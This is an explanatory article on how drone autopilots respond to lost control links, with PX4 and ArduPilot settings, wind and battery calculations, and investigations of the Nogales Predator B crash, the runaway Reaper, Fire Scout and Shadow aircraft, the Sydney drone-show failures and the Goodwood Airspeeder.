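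Otherwise the aircraft carries out the response the user chose. It can land, brake to a stop, fly home, retrace its outbound path (SmartRTL) or jump to a landing sequence stored in the mission. Separate settings let it continue a mission or a landing already in progress. If GPS is unusable, it lands where it is instead of returning. If the user enters the invalid value 99 by mistake, the aircraft lands if the hand controller fails and returns home if the ground station fails.

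For most failures, PX4 makes the aircraft hover or circle for a set number of seconds before responding, so that the pilot can notice the problem and override the response by switching modes. Moving the sticks during this pause doesn't override it, which might surprise a pilot who instinctively grabs them. PX4 suggests a longer pause for long-range flights, where the link may drop out often. If the pause is set to zero, the response starts immediately.

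PX4 also ranks its responses in order of increasing severity: warn, hold, return, land, stop the motors, and terminate the flight. If two failures call for different responses, the aircraft takes the more severe one. A drone set to return when the hand controller fails and to land when the ground station fails will therefore land if both fail. This ranking settles conflicts that the two contingency fields in NATO's waypoint message leave open. However, the more severe response is not always safer, since landing outranks returning even if the drone is over a lake and has a nearly full battery.

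If navigation fails during an automatic flight, or if navigation and the manual control link both fail, PX4 tries a series of fallbacks in order. It first attempts a return, which needs a global position and a stored home point. If it can't return, it lands using a local position estimate, for example from a downward-facing camera. With no position at all, a multicopter descends, drifting with the wind, while a fixed-wing aircraft first circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case the position comes back.

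That list is from the December 2026 development edition of the manual. The version 1.17 edition of PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* says only that a multicopter switches to a manual mode, with automatic height control if a height estimate is available. A manual mode is little help if the pilot's link has failed too, but the software may well have done more than that edition described.

When the link returns, an ArduPilot multicopter stays in its lost-link response, so an intermittent link can't keep switching it back and forth. The pilot has to move the mode switch to another position and back to take over. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* describes two stages for fixed-wing aircraft. A short loss triggers a temporary response, and the plane goes back to its previous mode if the signal returns. A longer loss normally sends it home.

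### A rule that counts losses

Each of these settings is simple, but together they allow too many combinations to test in flight. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) tried to make such software easier to check. They worked at SRI International, Honeywell and the University of Washington, with funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. They tried their approach on a module for ArduPilot multicopters that responds to a low battery, loss of GPS, a boundary breach or loss of communication. They wrote the module's requirements in a constrained language that their tools could convert into test cases and a mathematical model. A program called a model checker then analyzed whether the model had the required properties.

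The communication rule appears to combine a three-second timeout, a rally point (a stored safe place other than home), a five-second retry, a return to launch and a count of three losses. One way to write it out in full is:

1. If no heartbeat arrives for three seconds, declare lost link, add one to the count of losses and fly to the rally point.
2. If the count has reached three, return to launch from there and do not resume the mission, even if the link recovers.
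3. Otherwise, try to regain the link for five seconds at the rally point. If it returns, resume the mission.
4. If it is still down after five seconds, return to launch.

The effect of the five seconds depends heavily on when they start. If they start when the aircraft reaches the rally point, it tries again to reconnect from a place the planner could have chosen for good reception. If they start when the link fails, a drone flying at 12 meters per second gets only 60 meters toward the rally point before turning for home.

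The limit on the count is for an aircraft at the edge of its radio range, which could otherwise fly out, lose the link, recover it at the rally point and fly out again until its battery ran low. None of the four steps checks the battery, so the low-battery response has to take priority. Shankar and colleagues ranked the module's contingencies to handle cases like this.

### Three kilometers from home

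A drone with an airspeed of 12 meters per second that loses its link 3 kilometers from home needs 3,000 ÷ 12 = 250 seconds to return in still air. A headwind of 8 meters per second cuts its ground speed to 4 meters per second and triples the return time to 750 seconds, or 12.5 minutes. With a headwind of 10 meters per second, the return takes 25 minutes, and at 12 the drone makes no progress.

With the 8-meter-per-second wind behind it, the drone took only 150 seconds to fly out. If a full battery lasts 25 minutes at a steady rate of use and has 40 percent left when the link fails, the drone can fly for another 600 seconds, more than twice the time it needs to return in still air. Against the wind, it covers 2.1 kilometers in 525 seconds, leaving the battery at 5 percent. If the user has set 5 percent as the emergency level for an immediate landing, PX4 abandons the return and lands the drone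 900 meters short of home, regardless of what is below it.

A fixed battery threshold can't prevent this because it doesn't account for distance. QGroundControl's *Failsafes (ArduPilot)*, a manual for ground-station software, describes two thresholds in ArduPilot, low and critical, each of which triggers its own action. The user can set them by voltage or remaining charge.

PX4 can also compare the battery's remaining flight time with the time needed to get home, including the climb, descent and landing, plus a safety margin. In the example, it would have to start the return with at least 750 seconds left, which is half the battery. PX4's description of this estimate doesn't mention wind. If the estimate assumed still air, the user would need to multiply it by three.

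This protection can also be missing without the pilot knowing. Some batteries report their own remaining time, but for others PX4 needs the battery's capacity to estimate it, and that setting is blank by default. Without an estimate, the aircraft neither returns early nor warns the pilot, which leaves only the fixed battery levels as protection.

In July 2023, wind at more than twice the drones' limit wrecked a 500-drone light show at Docklands in Melbourne. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, puts that limit at about 8 meters per second. According to ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, the pilot could see soon after launch that many drones were out of position, but the swarm automatically continued toward the show area. The wind triggered failsafes, and 427 drones ended up in the harbor. No preprogrammed response that relies on holding position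 or flying home can work in wind faster than the aircraft can fly.

### DJI's return-to-home and the compass

The Inspire 2 can return home when the pilot presses a button, when the battery is low, or when the controller signal is lost for more than three seconds. Return-to-home after signal loss requires a recorded home point and a working compass. GPS gives the drone's position, but the autopilot uses the compass to determine which way the drone is facing. If the heading is wrong, the autopilot will push the aircraft in the wrong direction.

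On 15 January 2021, an Inspire 2 drone took off from the marina at Cockle Bay, in central Sydney, for a filming job. About a second later, strong magnetic interference disrupted its compass. It pitched forward, stopped responding to the pilot and accelerated to 94 kilometers per hour. It broke a hotel window about 330 meters away, and flying glass slightly injured the guest inside.

DJI's analysis of the flight log found that the pilot's commands reached the aircraft throughout, although the frozen video and black screen must have looked like a lost link to the pilot. The failsafe responds only to the loss of the uplink, so it did not activate, and the compass fault would have disabled it anyway. The ATSB suggested that switching to a fully manual mode might have restored control, but the pilot had little time to do so, because at top speed the drone needed only 13 seconds to cover 330 meters.

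The ATSB's database has 94 reports of data-link problems with drones from 2017 to 2020, 55 of them involving DJI aircraft. Forty-three of those 55 ended in a collision with terrain, although the manuals for all the models describe an automatic return. As with the military crash files, the count probably leaves out successful returns.

### Home points, return heights and boats

The autopilot normally records the home point around take-off and can't check that it is a safe place to land. If the satellite fix is still poor then, the home point may be tens of meters off, which hardly matters in an open field but could put a drone launched from a jetty into the water. Coordinates left over from a previous job are worse, because the drone will fly toward the old site until its battery runs low. The Inspire 2 pilot checked for both risks by confirming that the drone had satellite reception and that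 the home point matched the take-off position.

Drone light shows also depend on stored positions. DroneXL reports that a failed data transfer and a misaligned position caused an accident at a 2024 show in Orlando, Florida.

The pilot also sets the return height in advance, usually as a height above the take-off point. Suppose the pilot takes off in a valley beside a 90-meter ridge and leaves the return height at 60 meters. The drone crosses the ridge at 110 meters and descends on the far side, where the ridge blocks the radio link. It then climbs to 60 meters, flies straight for home and hits the slope 30 meters below the top.

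When terrain blocks a link, it lies on the line between the drone and the controller. The home point is usually right beside the controller, so the straight route home leads into the same terrain. ArduPilot's SmartRTL avoids this by retracing the outbound path, which makes the flight longer. A greater return height also works, but the climb uses battery and the wind is usually stronger higher up. Even if the right height is set, the drone may not reach it, as the Dudley quarry accident showed.

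When a drone launches from a moving boat, its home point goes out of date as the boat travels. At 5 knots, the boat is 3.1 kilometers from the take-off point after a 20-minute flight, and a drone that returns there will come down in open water. The crew can't correct the home point once the link is lost, but they know where the drone is going and can take the boat back there. If they had updated the home point every minute, they would have only about 150 meters to travel back, plus the distance the boat covered before anyone noticed the loss.

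### The Vivid Sydney drone show

On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones took off from Cockle Bay for a 7:30 p.m. light show at the Vivid Sydney festival. During the show, drones began to fall out of a double-helix formation, and 89 crashed. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbor and six hit nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. Nobody was hurt.

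SkyMagic, the company that ran the show, blamed an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency," according to SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*. The company said the change made the drones' positions less accurate, and a number of them started failsafe landings. DroneXL describes these drones as landing straight down, which put them in the water of Cockle Bay. Other drones reached the geofence, a virtual boundary around the show, and shut down so they would fall before leaving the safety zone. SkyMagic did not say how many of the 89 landed and how many shut down.

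By this account, the immediate trigger was a navigation problem caused by a radio problem, but that doesn't establish that the drones lost their control link. ATSB (2026) lists the accident under both "Datalink - RPAS" (remotely piloted aircraft systems) and collision with terrain, but it assigned those categories while still collecting evidence.

Interference with the radio link that carries position corrections is one possible explanation that fits both the company's account and the data-link label. Show drones fly close together, so many use corrections sent by radio from the ground to improve the accuracy of satellite positioning from meters to centimeters. Interference with that radio would make positions less accurate even if the satellite signals were fine. Interference with the satellite signals could look much the same from the shore. SkyMagic later spoke of outside interference,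 and Nelson (2026) reported in *Earth-Bound* that the company saw no early sign of foul play. ATSB expected to finish its investigation in the last quarter of 2026, and no final report had appeared by early December.

The failsafes themselves seem to have worked. SkyMagic said that no drone crossed the boundary, and the festival knew of none that had landed outside the exclusion zone. Cutting the motors at the boundary would be dangerous above a crowd, but the organizers had kept people out of the area below. The company lost 89 aircraft, which was an acceptable loss to keep them away from the spectators.

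A milder response before the boundary might have saved some of the Sydney drones. The development version of PX4 adds a second geofence inside the first, where a drone can stop and hold before it reaches the outer fence that ends its flight. The gap between the fences must be at least the stopping distance, v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. A drone flying at 12 meters per second and decelerating at 3 meters per second squared needs 24 meters, plus an allowance for wind and position error. Position error was the problem in Sydney, so the drones might have misjudged the inner boundary too.

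With a thousand drones in the same radio environment, one disturbance could set off the same responses in dozens of them at once. SkyMagic said the problem had not shown up in testing, rehearsal or the checks immediately before take-off. The festival replaced the remaining drone shows with fireworks.

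## The Predator B crash near Nogales, 2006

On 25 April 2006 the crew of a Predator B over southern Arizona switched off its ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link response. Nobody in the control station knew that the engine had already stopped. The aircraft glided into a hillside northwest of Nogales, within 100 yards of a house, and injured no one. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border. Its manufacturer, General Atomics, flew and maintained it under contract. It had a wingspan of 66 feet and a maximum weight of 10,000 pounds. The crash led to the first investigation of an uncrewed aircraft accident by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

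### Two consoles and one lever

The control station at Libby Army Airfield had two nearly identical consoles. The remote pilot flew from one, and a Border Patrol agent worked the aircraft's camera from the other. Either console could fly the aircraft, so the camera console also served as the pilot's backup.

Both consoles had a "condition lever" whose function depended on the console's role. On the console used to fly the aircraft, the forward position kept the fuel valve open, the middle position closed it, and the aft position turned the propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. On the console used to run the camera, the lever adjusted the iris. The middle position locked the iris, and camera operators usually left the lever there.

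According to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007), a technician could not connect the pilot's console to the aircraft before take-off, and the manufacturer's support staff, who had never seen the problem, told him to swap the main processor cards between the two consoles. Both consoles then connected, and the aircraft left almost two hours late. Nobody had found the fault, and the swap may have only moved it to the backup console.

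The accident pilot began his second turn at the controls at 3:00 a.m. Soon afterward a screen on his console went blank and came back with frozen data, so he moved to the camera console. The checklist told him to match its levers to those on the console he was leaving. He later said that he was in a hurry and did not use the checklist. The recorded data show what followed:

| Time (a.m.) | Event |
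|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the camera console |
| 3:32:58 | The lever registers in the "stop" position |
| 3:33:01 | An engine-out warning appears |
| 3:33:15 | The camera video stops |
| 3:33:48 | A speed warning appears, and the nose pitches up, then down |
| 3:34:11 | The aircraft enters a left turn |
| 3:35:03 | All data and video stop |

The last entry probably marks when the technician switched off the transmitter. If so, the crew had the engine-out warning in front of them for two minutes.

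### What the crew believed

The warning appeared low on the console, among other highlighted messages that were not sorted by urgency. The upper display, where a pilot would normally see engine readings turn red, was blank because camera operators don't need flight data. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and the technician who heard it thought the aircraft had lost its backup satellite link. He may well have been right, since an aircraft without engine power switches that link off to save the battery.

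The pilot and the technician gave different accounts of the decision. The pilot said he saw that the aircraft was not holding altitude, did not know why, and decided to shut off the transmitter. The technician recalled the pilot saying that the camera console had locked up too. He said he then told the pilot to put the aircraft into its lost-link response, unplugged the processor rack of the pilot's console, and opened the transmitter's circuit breaker.

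The camera console had not locked up. In a letter to CBP, *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB concluded from the recorded data that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. In July 2004, the Coast Guard was operating a very similar aircraft, an Altair, when its engine stopped after the same kind of switch between consoles, and the crew restarted it.

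The falling altitude reading was a clue that data were still arriving, because a frozen console would have kept displaying the old altitude. However, the pilot may have read the altitude from a separate tracking display, in which case it was not evidence that the console was working.

### The stored route, with and without an engine

If the engine had been running, the aircraft would normally have turned to a preset heading and climbed at full power for 51 seconds. It would then have flown to a point 2.5 nautical miles away at a preset altitude and joined a loop of stored waypoints. It could not land by itself, so it would have circled until the crew restored the link or the fuel ran out. The crew would probably have had hours to restart a console.

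The stored lost-link settings were wrong that night even for an aircraft that was working normally. The pilot expected a climb to 15,000 feet, but the colleague who prepared the flight had entered a lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, and nobody changed it after the aircraft left the take-off area. The programmed response skipped the initial climb if the aircraft was already above the preset altitude. The aircraft would have descended 6,000 feet from its authorized altitude of 15,000 feet, leaving the block between 14,000 and 16,000 feet where the FAA had restricted other traffic. It would also have been harder to reach by radio, since the FAA had raised the operating altitude from 13,000 to 15,000 feet that same month to preserve the line of sight to the ground antenna.

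Without an engine, the aircraft could steer toward the waypoints but could not hold altitude. Radar and recorded data show that it began the lost-link route. It descended from about 15,000 feet to the ground at 3,800 feet in roughly 17 minutes, or about 660 feet per minute, dropping below the line of sight on the way.

The aircraft could sometimes restart its engine automatically, but only if the condition lever was in its running position. The onboard software could not open the fuel valve, so the valve stayed where the last command had left it. The satellite link, which does not need a line of sight to the ground station, was off because the engine had stopped, and the camera console's satellite control was already out of order. To save the aircraft, the crew had to command the lever forward over the line-of-sight link, which they had just shut down.

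### Switching off the link on purpose

The crew had some reason to trust the lost-link response, because the aircraft had returned to its base after earlier link losses. A smaller mobile control station had also been running throughout the flight, and the technician planned to regain control from there. He meant the link to be lost only for as long as it took to change stations. A pilot who believes that both his consoles are frozen can't steer the aircraft anyway, and it is better for the aircraft to fly a stored route than to keep following an old command.

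The plan assumed that the aircraft could hold its altitude while the crew changed stations. Nobody checked this assumption, although the pilot had already seen evidence against it. An aircraft that is losing altitude for an unknown reason will probably keep descending after the link is cut, because the stored lost-link response depends on the same engine, battery and controls. The crew could restore the link by turning the transmitter back on, but only while the aircraft was high enough to receive the signal.

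The pilot had telephoned his instructor, who was in a building across the ramp. The instructor arrived shortly after the technician had cut the transmitter, looked at the console and said that the controls were in the wrong positions. He tried to reach the aircraft from both stations, but it was already too low. If he had arrived a few minutes earlier, or if the pilot had waited for him, he would probably have noticed the control positions in time to save the aircraft.

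Deliberately starting a lost-link response makes sense when the fault is on the ground and the aircraft is working properly, but a fault on the aircraft can look much the same to a crew with blank or frozen screens. In an ordinary link failure, the crew cannot find out which fault they have. The Nogales crew was still receiving data, so before giving up the link they could have checked the engine, altitude and stored route, and confirmed that the mobile station was ready to take over.

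### What air traffic control knew

At 3:40, about five minutes after the data stopped, the pilot told the air traffic control center in Albuquerque that he had lost the data link. He did not mention that the aircraft had left its protected altitudes, and neither he nor the controllers declared an emergency. The FAA's authorization for the flights required him to immediately report the lost-link route, last known position, remaining fuel and several other items. He and the center never discussed which route the aircraft would fly.

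The controllers had no altitude or identity code for the aircraft because it had switched off its transponder to save power after the engine stopped. The NTSB's documents give different times for this. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the FAA, puts it at about 3:33, while the brief gives 3:39:45 as the time the controller lost the signal. The earlier time fits the engine failure better, though another radar facility recorded a last transponder reply at 3:35.

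The FAA's authorization, CBP and the controllers each had a different lost-link route. The authorization described a series of 30-minute holds that led back toward Libby. CBP had loaded a route that did not return to the airfield, and it had not told the controllers. The controllers were also unfamiliar with the authorized route, although they had attended a 30-minute briefing on the authorization the month before. They expected the aircraft to fly home at 15,000 feet because it had done so after earlier link losses.

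The Albuquerque controller closed the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground, a sensible precaution because the aircraft's altitude was unknown. His supervisor waited about 45 minutes for a call saying it had landed, then did not know what to do. Controllers did not know the aircraft's position for nearly three hours, and the center never issued an alert for a missing aircraft. Its manager later said he had not considered the crash an aircraft accident, because nobody had been on board.

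### Causes in equipment, checklists, training and oversight

In its probable cause statement, the NTSB cited the pilot's failure to use the checklist when he changed consoles and the absence of an instructor from the control station. It listed the repeated console failures, the manufacturer's maintenance and CBP's weak supervision as contributing factors. The statement does not mention the decision to switch off the transmitter.

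The equipment made the pilot's mistake easy to commit and hard to notice. The consoles had also been freezing for months. They locked up nine times in three months according to the letters, and 16 times over the longer period since 12 December 2005 according to the brief. Crews treated the lock-ups as routine and cleared them by turning the power off and on. Investigators could not reproduce the fault in tests after the accident.

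Following the checklist would have prevented the engine failure, but it was written for two people. It called for pilots in both seats, who were to "be prepared to switch back." Under CBP's procedures, the technician should have taken the second seat and helped with the checklist. Instead, he stood, moving between the consoles and his workstation, and then unplugged the console they might have switched back to.

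The pilot had 519 hours on the Predator A, which has no condition lever, and 27 on the Predator B. His training record showed that he had not completed the ground or flight exercises on handing over control. A CBP trainee had verbally approved him on condition that an instructor be in the room. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force representative who reviewed such approvals rejected the approval because of the missing training.

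CBP was supposed to catch these problems, but it had no maintenance engineers qualified to judge the contractor's work. It operated the aircraft and, for most purposes, regulated itself, because the FAA has limited authority over government aircraft. The FAA had also waived the requirement for CBP to certify the aircraft as airworthy, citing national security and experience with similar aircraft.

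In *The Hidden Human Factors in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Johnson and Shea (2008) traced the accident back through these conditions and put less weight on the pilot. They argue that with no one on board, operators are tempted to accept work-arounds that the rest of aviation would refuse, such as swapping a suspect circuit board and taking off. The months of unexplained lock-ups support this argument. But the missed checklist was still the last ordinary precaution that would have kept the engine running.

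### The recommendations and what followed

The NTSB made 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and five to the FAA. It found that CBP had no standard method for choosing safe lost-link routes. A contractor had picked the waypoints from a satellite-image website, and CBP had checked them on the same website, where some images were one to three years old. The NTSB asked for routes that kept risk to people on the ground low, made the link easier to recover, and led to a safe place to crash if the link stayed down. It also asked for pilots to be trained in what the aircraft would do, and for a way to restart the engine during a lost link without line-of-sight radio.

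The NTSB recommended that remote pilots and air traffic controllers meet regularly in person to discuss topics including lost-link routes. It also asked the FAA to apply its emergency procedures for crewed aircraft to uncrewed ones and to require transponders that keep working on battery power.

By October 2007 CBP had reviewed its program and written new policies. A proposed design change would block a transfer of control between consoles if their levers were in different positions, but the board had not received the details it needed to evaluate the change. Another console lock-up occurred after the accident, in November 2006, during a CBP Predator B flight. The pilot commanded the aircraft back to the airfield, but a camera fault altered his view during the landing and he steered off the runway, causing minor damage.

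The best evidence of later changes is a 2012 survey by Concannon and Worrells, in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System*. They asked pilots and camera operators, most of them at CBP, whether various measures were in place:

| Measure | Crew members who agreed |
|---|---|
| Lost-link routes limit the risk to people on the ground | 38 of 38 |
| Without a link, the aircraft goes to a safe zone to end its flight | 39 of 39 |
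| Crews receive training on the lost-link flight path | 38 of 39 |
| The transponder keeps working if the engine stops | 37 of 39 |
| The design prevents accidental engine shutdown | 34 of 39 |
| The engine can restart without the control link | 32 of 39 |
| The organization has dealt with the causes of console lock-ups | 28 of 39 |
| Crews and controllers hold regular reviews | 22 of 39 |
| The organization records control station telephone calls | 4 of 39 |

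These answers are opinions, and Concannon worked for General Atomics. Crews can know whether they have had a training course, but few will have tested an engine restart with the link down. Still, the near-unanimous answers on lost-link routes suggest a real change from 2006, when pilots did not know the first leg their aircraft would fly. The improvement in contact with controllers was less clear, and ten of the 39 were undecided about whether the reviews took place. The low figure for telephone recording matters because the pilot and controllers used the telephone during the 2006 search, and investigators could not reconstruct what they said.

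## Aircraft that did not carry out their programmed response

At Nogales the aircraft began its stored route but could not complete it without engine power. Three other aircraft flew elsewhere after losing their control links: a US Air Force Reaper headed for Tajikistan in 2009, a Navy helicopter flew toward Washington in 2010, and an Army surveillance drone went from Arizona to Colorado in 2017. At Goodwood in England in 2019, a racing demonstrator kept going after losing its link, as its designers had intended, but the switch meant to stop it failed. Of the four operators, only the Navy announced a definite cause, and it gave few details.

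### The Reaper and the Tajik border

The MQ-9 Reaper is the armed military version of the Predator B. On 13 September 2009 a crew lost control of one during a combat mission over Afghanistan, according to the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan*. The aircraft should have flown a stored lost-link route, as the Nogales aircraft tried to do, but it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country. An Air Force fighter brought it down in the remote north, where it hit a mountainside at about 5:30 a.m. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries.

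Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) adds details from a New York Times report on leaked military documents. After controllers in the United States had tried repeatedly to regain control, an F-15E from Bagram Airfield fired a Sidewinder missile that destroyed the Reaper's engine. At the last minute, a controller regained the link and deliberately steered the aircraft into the mountain.

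If that account is right, the aircraft's receiver and flight controls still worked after a missile hit it. A general electrical failure is therefore unlikely, and the fault was more probably in the link, the control station or the software that should have started the stored route. Alternatively, the aircraft may have been flying a stored route that somebody had entered wrongly, since the track would look the same from outside. The Air Force said a board would investigate, but the published accounts give neither a cause nor a remedy.

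### A command that arrived at the wrong moment

The MQ-8B Fire Scout is an uncrewed Navy helicopter that weighs up to 3,150 pounds. FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010) reported that operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with one on 2 August 2010, about 75 minutes into a test flight. A Navy officer quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said its program should have made it return to the airfield immediately and land. Instead, it flew 23 miles roughly northwest, into the restricted airspace around Washington.

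The operators moved to another ground control station, restored the link and landed the helicopter at Webster Field, a nearby annex of the base. The Nogales crew had planned the same switch. It worked in Maryland because the helicopter was still flying normally, and its success suggests that the original break was in the first station or its radio.

Operators regained control of the robotic helicopter after 20 minutes, according to *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), an AFP report in Space Daily. If the helicopter flew 23 miles in that time, its average speed was about 69 miles per hour. The Navy said it never came closer to Washington than 40 miles, which would have taken about 35 more minutes to cover at that speed.

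The Navy blamed a "software anomaly." The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) gives a more specific explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link response, and the software abandoned the response. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two nearly simultaneous events the software handles first. For example, the timer might run out and the software prepare to turn for home, but a stray command then gets through and the software cancels the turn. The link fails again at once, and nothing restarts the timer.

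Testing can easily miss such a fault. Suppose the software is vulnerable for a tenth of a second, and a failing link lets one command through every ten seconds on average. The fault would then occur in only about one lost link in 100. The Fire Scout fleet had flown just over 1,000 hours since December 2006 and may not have had many more than 100 lost links in that time. NATO's "required manual restore time" covers the same few seconds before the maneuver.

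The helicopter's transponder reported the lost link to air traffic control, so the software had detected the failure and changed the code but not the course. A controller who relied on the code would have expected the helicopter to turn back, but the Navy was also in contact with the FAA throughout.

The Navy restricted how it flew the aircraft, wrote a software fix and expected to resume flights in early September. Having an intact helicopter to examine probably helped the engineers.

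### From Arizona to Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca, in southern Arizona, launched an RQ-7B Shadow on a training flight. The Shadow is a 450-pound surveillance drone with a 20-foot wingspan. It lost its connection with the ground crew soon after launch, according to Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US*. Its software can send it back to the launch point when the connection is lost. The Army searched in Arizona, found nothing, and concluded that the aircraft had probably broken up nearby. Nine days after the launch, a hiker found it in a tree near Evergreen, Colorado, west of Denver.

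Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who had worked on policy for uncrewed systems, thought the emergency programming might have failed and left the aircraft on its last heading. The radar track only partly supports this. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, then turned sharply through 90 degrees and flew north. Strong winds from the southwest could have pushed it gradually off a fixed heading, but they were unlikely to have caused a sharp turn. A stored instruction or a second fault on board probably caused it. Scharre's explanation could still be right for the long northward leg.

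The distance is easier to explain, because the Shadow may simply have flown until it was nearly out of fuel. Civil Air Patrol analysts who reconstructed the track lost the aircraft on radar after about 400 miles and five hours and ten minutes, an average of 77 miles per hour. At that speed, the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, for a total of just over eight hours, which is within the Shadow's endurance of nine.

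The control station's radio reaches 77 miles, so by that estimate the Shadow could have flown out of range about an hour after launch. After that, no command from Fort Huachuca would have reached it, including one to end the flight. A boundary stored on board, like the geofence at the Sydney drone show, could have operated without the radio, but only with working navigation and software, and one of those may have failed.

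A Fort Huachuca spokeswoman said the Army would look into the cause, according to CBS News' *Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado*. The Army and Textron, the manufacturer, then declined to give details while the Army investigated. Neither has announced a cause or a correction.

### Faults that disable the link and the response together

An aircraft may also fail to follow its stored route because it can no longer fly. In the US Air Force's *MQ-1B, T/N 06-3160, 22 June 2015*, investigators concluded that fuel had leaked into a Predator's engine compartment and caught fire. The fire damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls, and then the engine failed. Without thrust or effective controls, the aircraft could not follow its lost-link route. Its last transmission showed it in an uncontrolled turn with the engine stopped.

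A Predator crashed in southeastern Turkey on 21 August 2017 without attempting its programmed emergency mission. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) gives the cause as the loss of a satellite link. According to the US Air Force investigation, the aircraft did not begin the mission because its primary control module, a critical part of the flight controls, had most likely failed, as the manufacturer, General Atomics, found. The aircraft had been flying normally at 13,000 feet when the link was lost, and the crew were still trying to restore it when radar controllers told them that the aircraft had crashed. The lost link was probably the first sign of a failure on the aircraft that the crew could not have fixed by working on the connection.

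Some failures are hard to explain because the aircraft was never found. A Predator that lost its return link on 13 May 2009 never came back to its base, and nobody found a crash site, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). Another disappeared on 4 September 2017. In the US Air Force's *MQ-1B, T/N 05-03143, 4 September 2017*, the investigator gave the cause as a lost link that the crew could not restore "for unknown reasons." That finding does not explain why the stored response failed, and the evidence for that was probably in the missing wreckage.

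A link can also stay up when nobody can use it. In August 2021, a workstation locked up nearly 14 hours into the flight of an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance aircraft. Investigators partly blamed the crash on a pilot who did not promptly cut the control link, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *RQ-4 Pilot and Instructor Faulted in Crash that Destroyed $64 Million Drone*. Presumably the aircraft did not start its lost-link response because its software still detected a link.

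Crews can make the reverse mistake. In another accident, a Reaper crew tried to abandon a take-off after reaching the speed for lifting the nose, and then cut the link. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that investigators repeated the situation in a simulator with the link left on. The aircraft stalled and hit the runway hard, but the investigators kept control until it stopped. A rule to always cut a troublesome link, or to never cut one, would have been wrong in one of these accidents.

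A stored response can also cause a crash when it works as designed. On 13 June 2021, a Reaper lost its downlink during take-off while the pilot was correcting a pull to the left. AFSOC, the Air Force's special operations command, explained that the software is designed to continue a take-off without the pilot once the aircraft passes certain points. With no one correcting the pull, the Reaper ran off the left side of the runway.

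### The Airspeeder at Goodwood

The Airspeeder Mk II was a battery-powered quadcopter, three meters long and weighing 95 kilograms. Alauda, an Australian company, built it as a three-quarter-scale version of a planned piloted racing aircraft. On 4 July 2019 the company flew it for about 200 guests at Goodwood Aerodrome in West Sussex. A festival with 35,000 visitors was taking place about a mile away.

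The Alauda Airspeeder Mk II had no satellite navigation and could not return home by itself. If the control link failed, it leveled itself and held each motor's last throttle setting, according to AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021). Alauda chose this to keep the aircraft stable while the pilot tried to reconnect. If the pilot could not reconnect, a crew member was to operate a "kill switch" that cut power to the flight controller and stopped the motors.

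The safety case that Alauda submitted to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), Britain's aviation regulator, understated the danger of losing the command link. It said that without commands the aircraft would "lose altitude gradually and crash land," but that would happen only after the battery ran down, which could take eight minutes. It also listed "invoke return to home" as a remedy for a runaway flight, although the aircraft had no such function. The CAA approved the flights without inspecting the aircraft.

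About 65 seconds after take-off, the pilot lost control as the aircraft began a climbing turn. It leveled itself, kept its throttle setting and went on climbing. The crew member beside the pilot typed the kill command into a laptop, but nothing happened, and the pilot told the guests to take cover.

The Airspeeder climbed for more than four minutes, initially at about 2,000 feet per minute. An analyst estimated from video that it reached 7,867 feet, give or take 750. Controlled airspace above Goodwood begins at about 6,500 feet, and airliners waiting to land at Gatwick circle there at about 7,000 feet and above. When the battery ran down, the aircraft flipped over and fell into a wheat field 40 meters from the nearest houses. It hit the ground with about 24,800 joules. A 5-kilogram object dropped from 3 meters hits with about 140 joules, which can be enough to kill. The wind was light, and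 a stronger wind might have carried the aircraft over Chichester, a city of 27,000 people.

The AAIB could not establish why the control link or the kill switch failed, partly because the aircraft had no flight recorder. After its own investigation, Alauda blamed a frequency conflict, probably caused by incorrect radio settings. The transmitter was set to a band that British rules did not allow for aircraft, and to 10 milliwatts, compared with the 1 watt Alauda had used in Australia. But the AAIB expected even 10 milliwatts to be enough to cover the display area.

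Damage from the day before may also explain why the kill switch failed. Alauda's other Airspeeder had made a hard landing on 3 July, and the company had moved that aircraft's control box, which contained both the flight controller and the kill switch, into the accident aircraft. The AAIB found that a relay and a power lead had broken off the kill switch's circuit board. Either break would have disabled the switch, but the accident impact could have caused both. When investigators reattached the parts, the switch worked every time.

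### Why termination needs an independent path

A crew is most likely to need flight termination when the control link has failed, so a termination command sent over that link would be useless. Alauda had therefore given the kill switch its own transmitter, receiver and battery, and had it use 433 megahertz instead of the control link's 915 megahertz.

The two systems also shared a box, so the same vibration or hard landing could damage both. Before the display, the crew carried the box around the edge of the flying area to check the control signal, but they did not check the kill switch's signal. The box was outside the aircraft during this test, so the test could not show whether the aircraft's aluminum frame blocked either radio.

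The kill switch also had no return signal, so although it worked before take-off, it could have failed at any time afterward without the crew knowing. The wartime Radioplane target avoided this problem by using a continuous tone, so a failed transmitter or receiver ended the flight at once.

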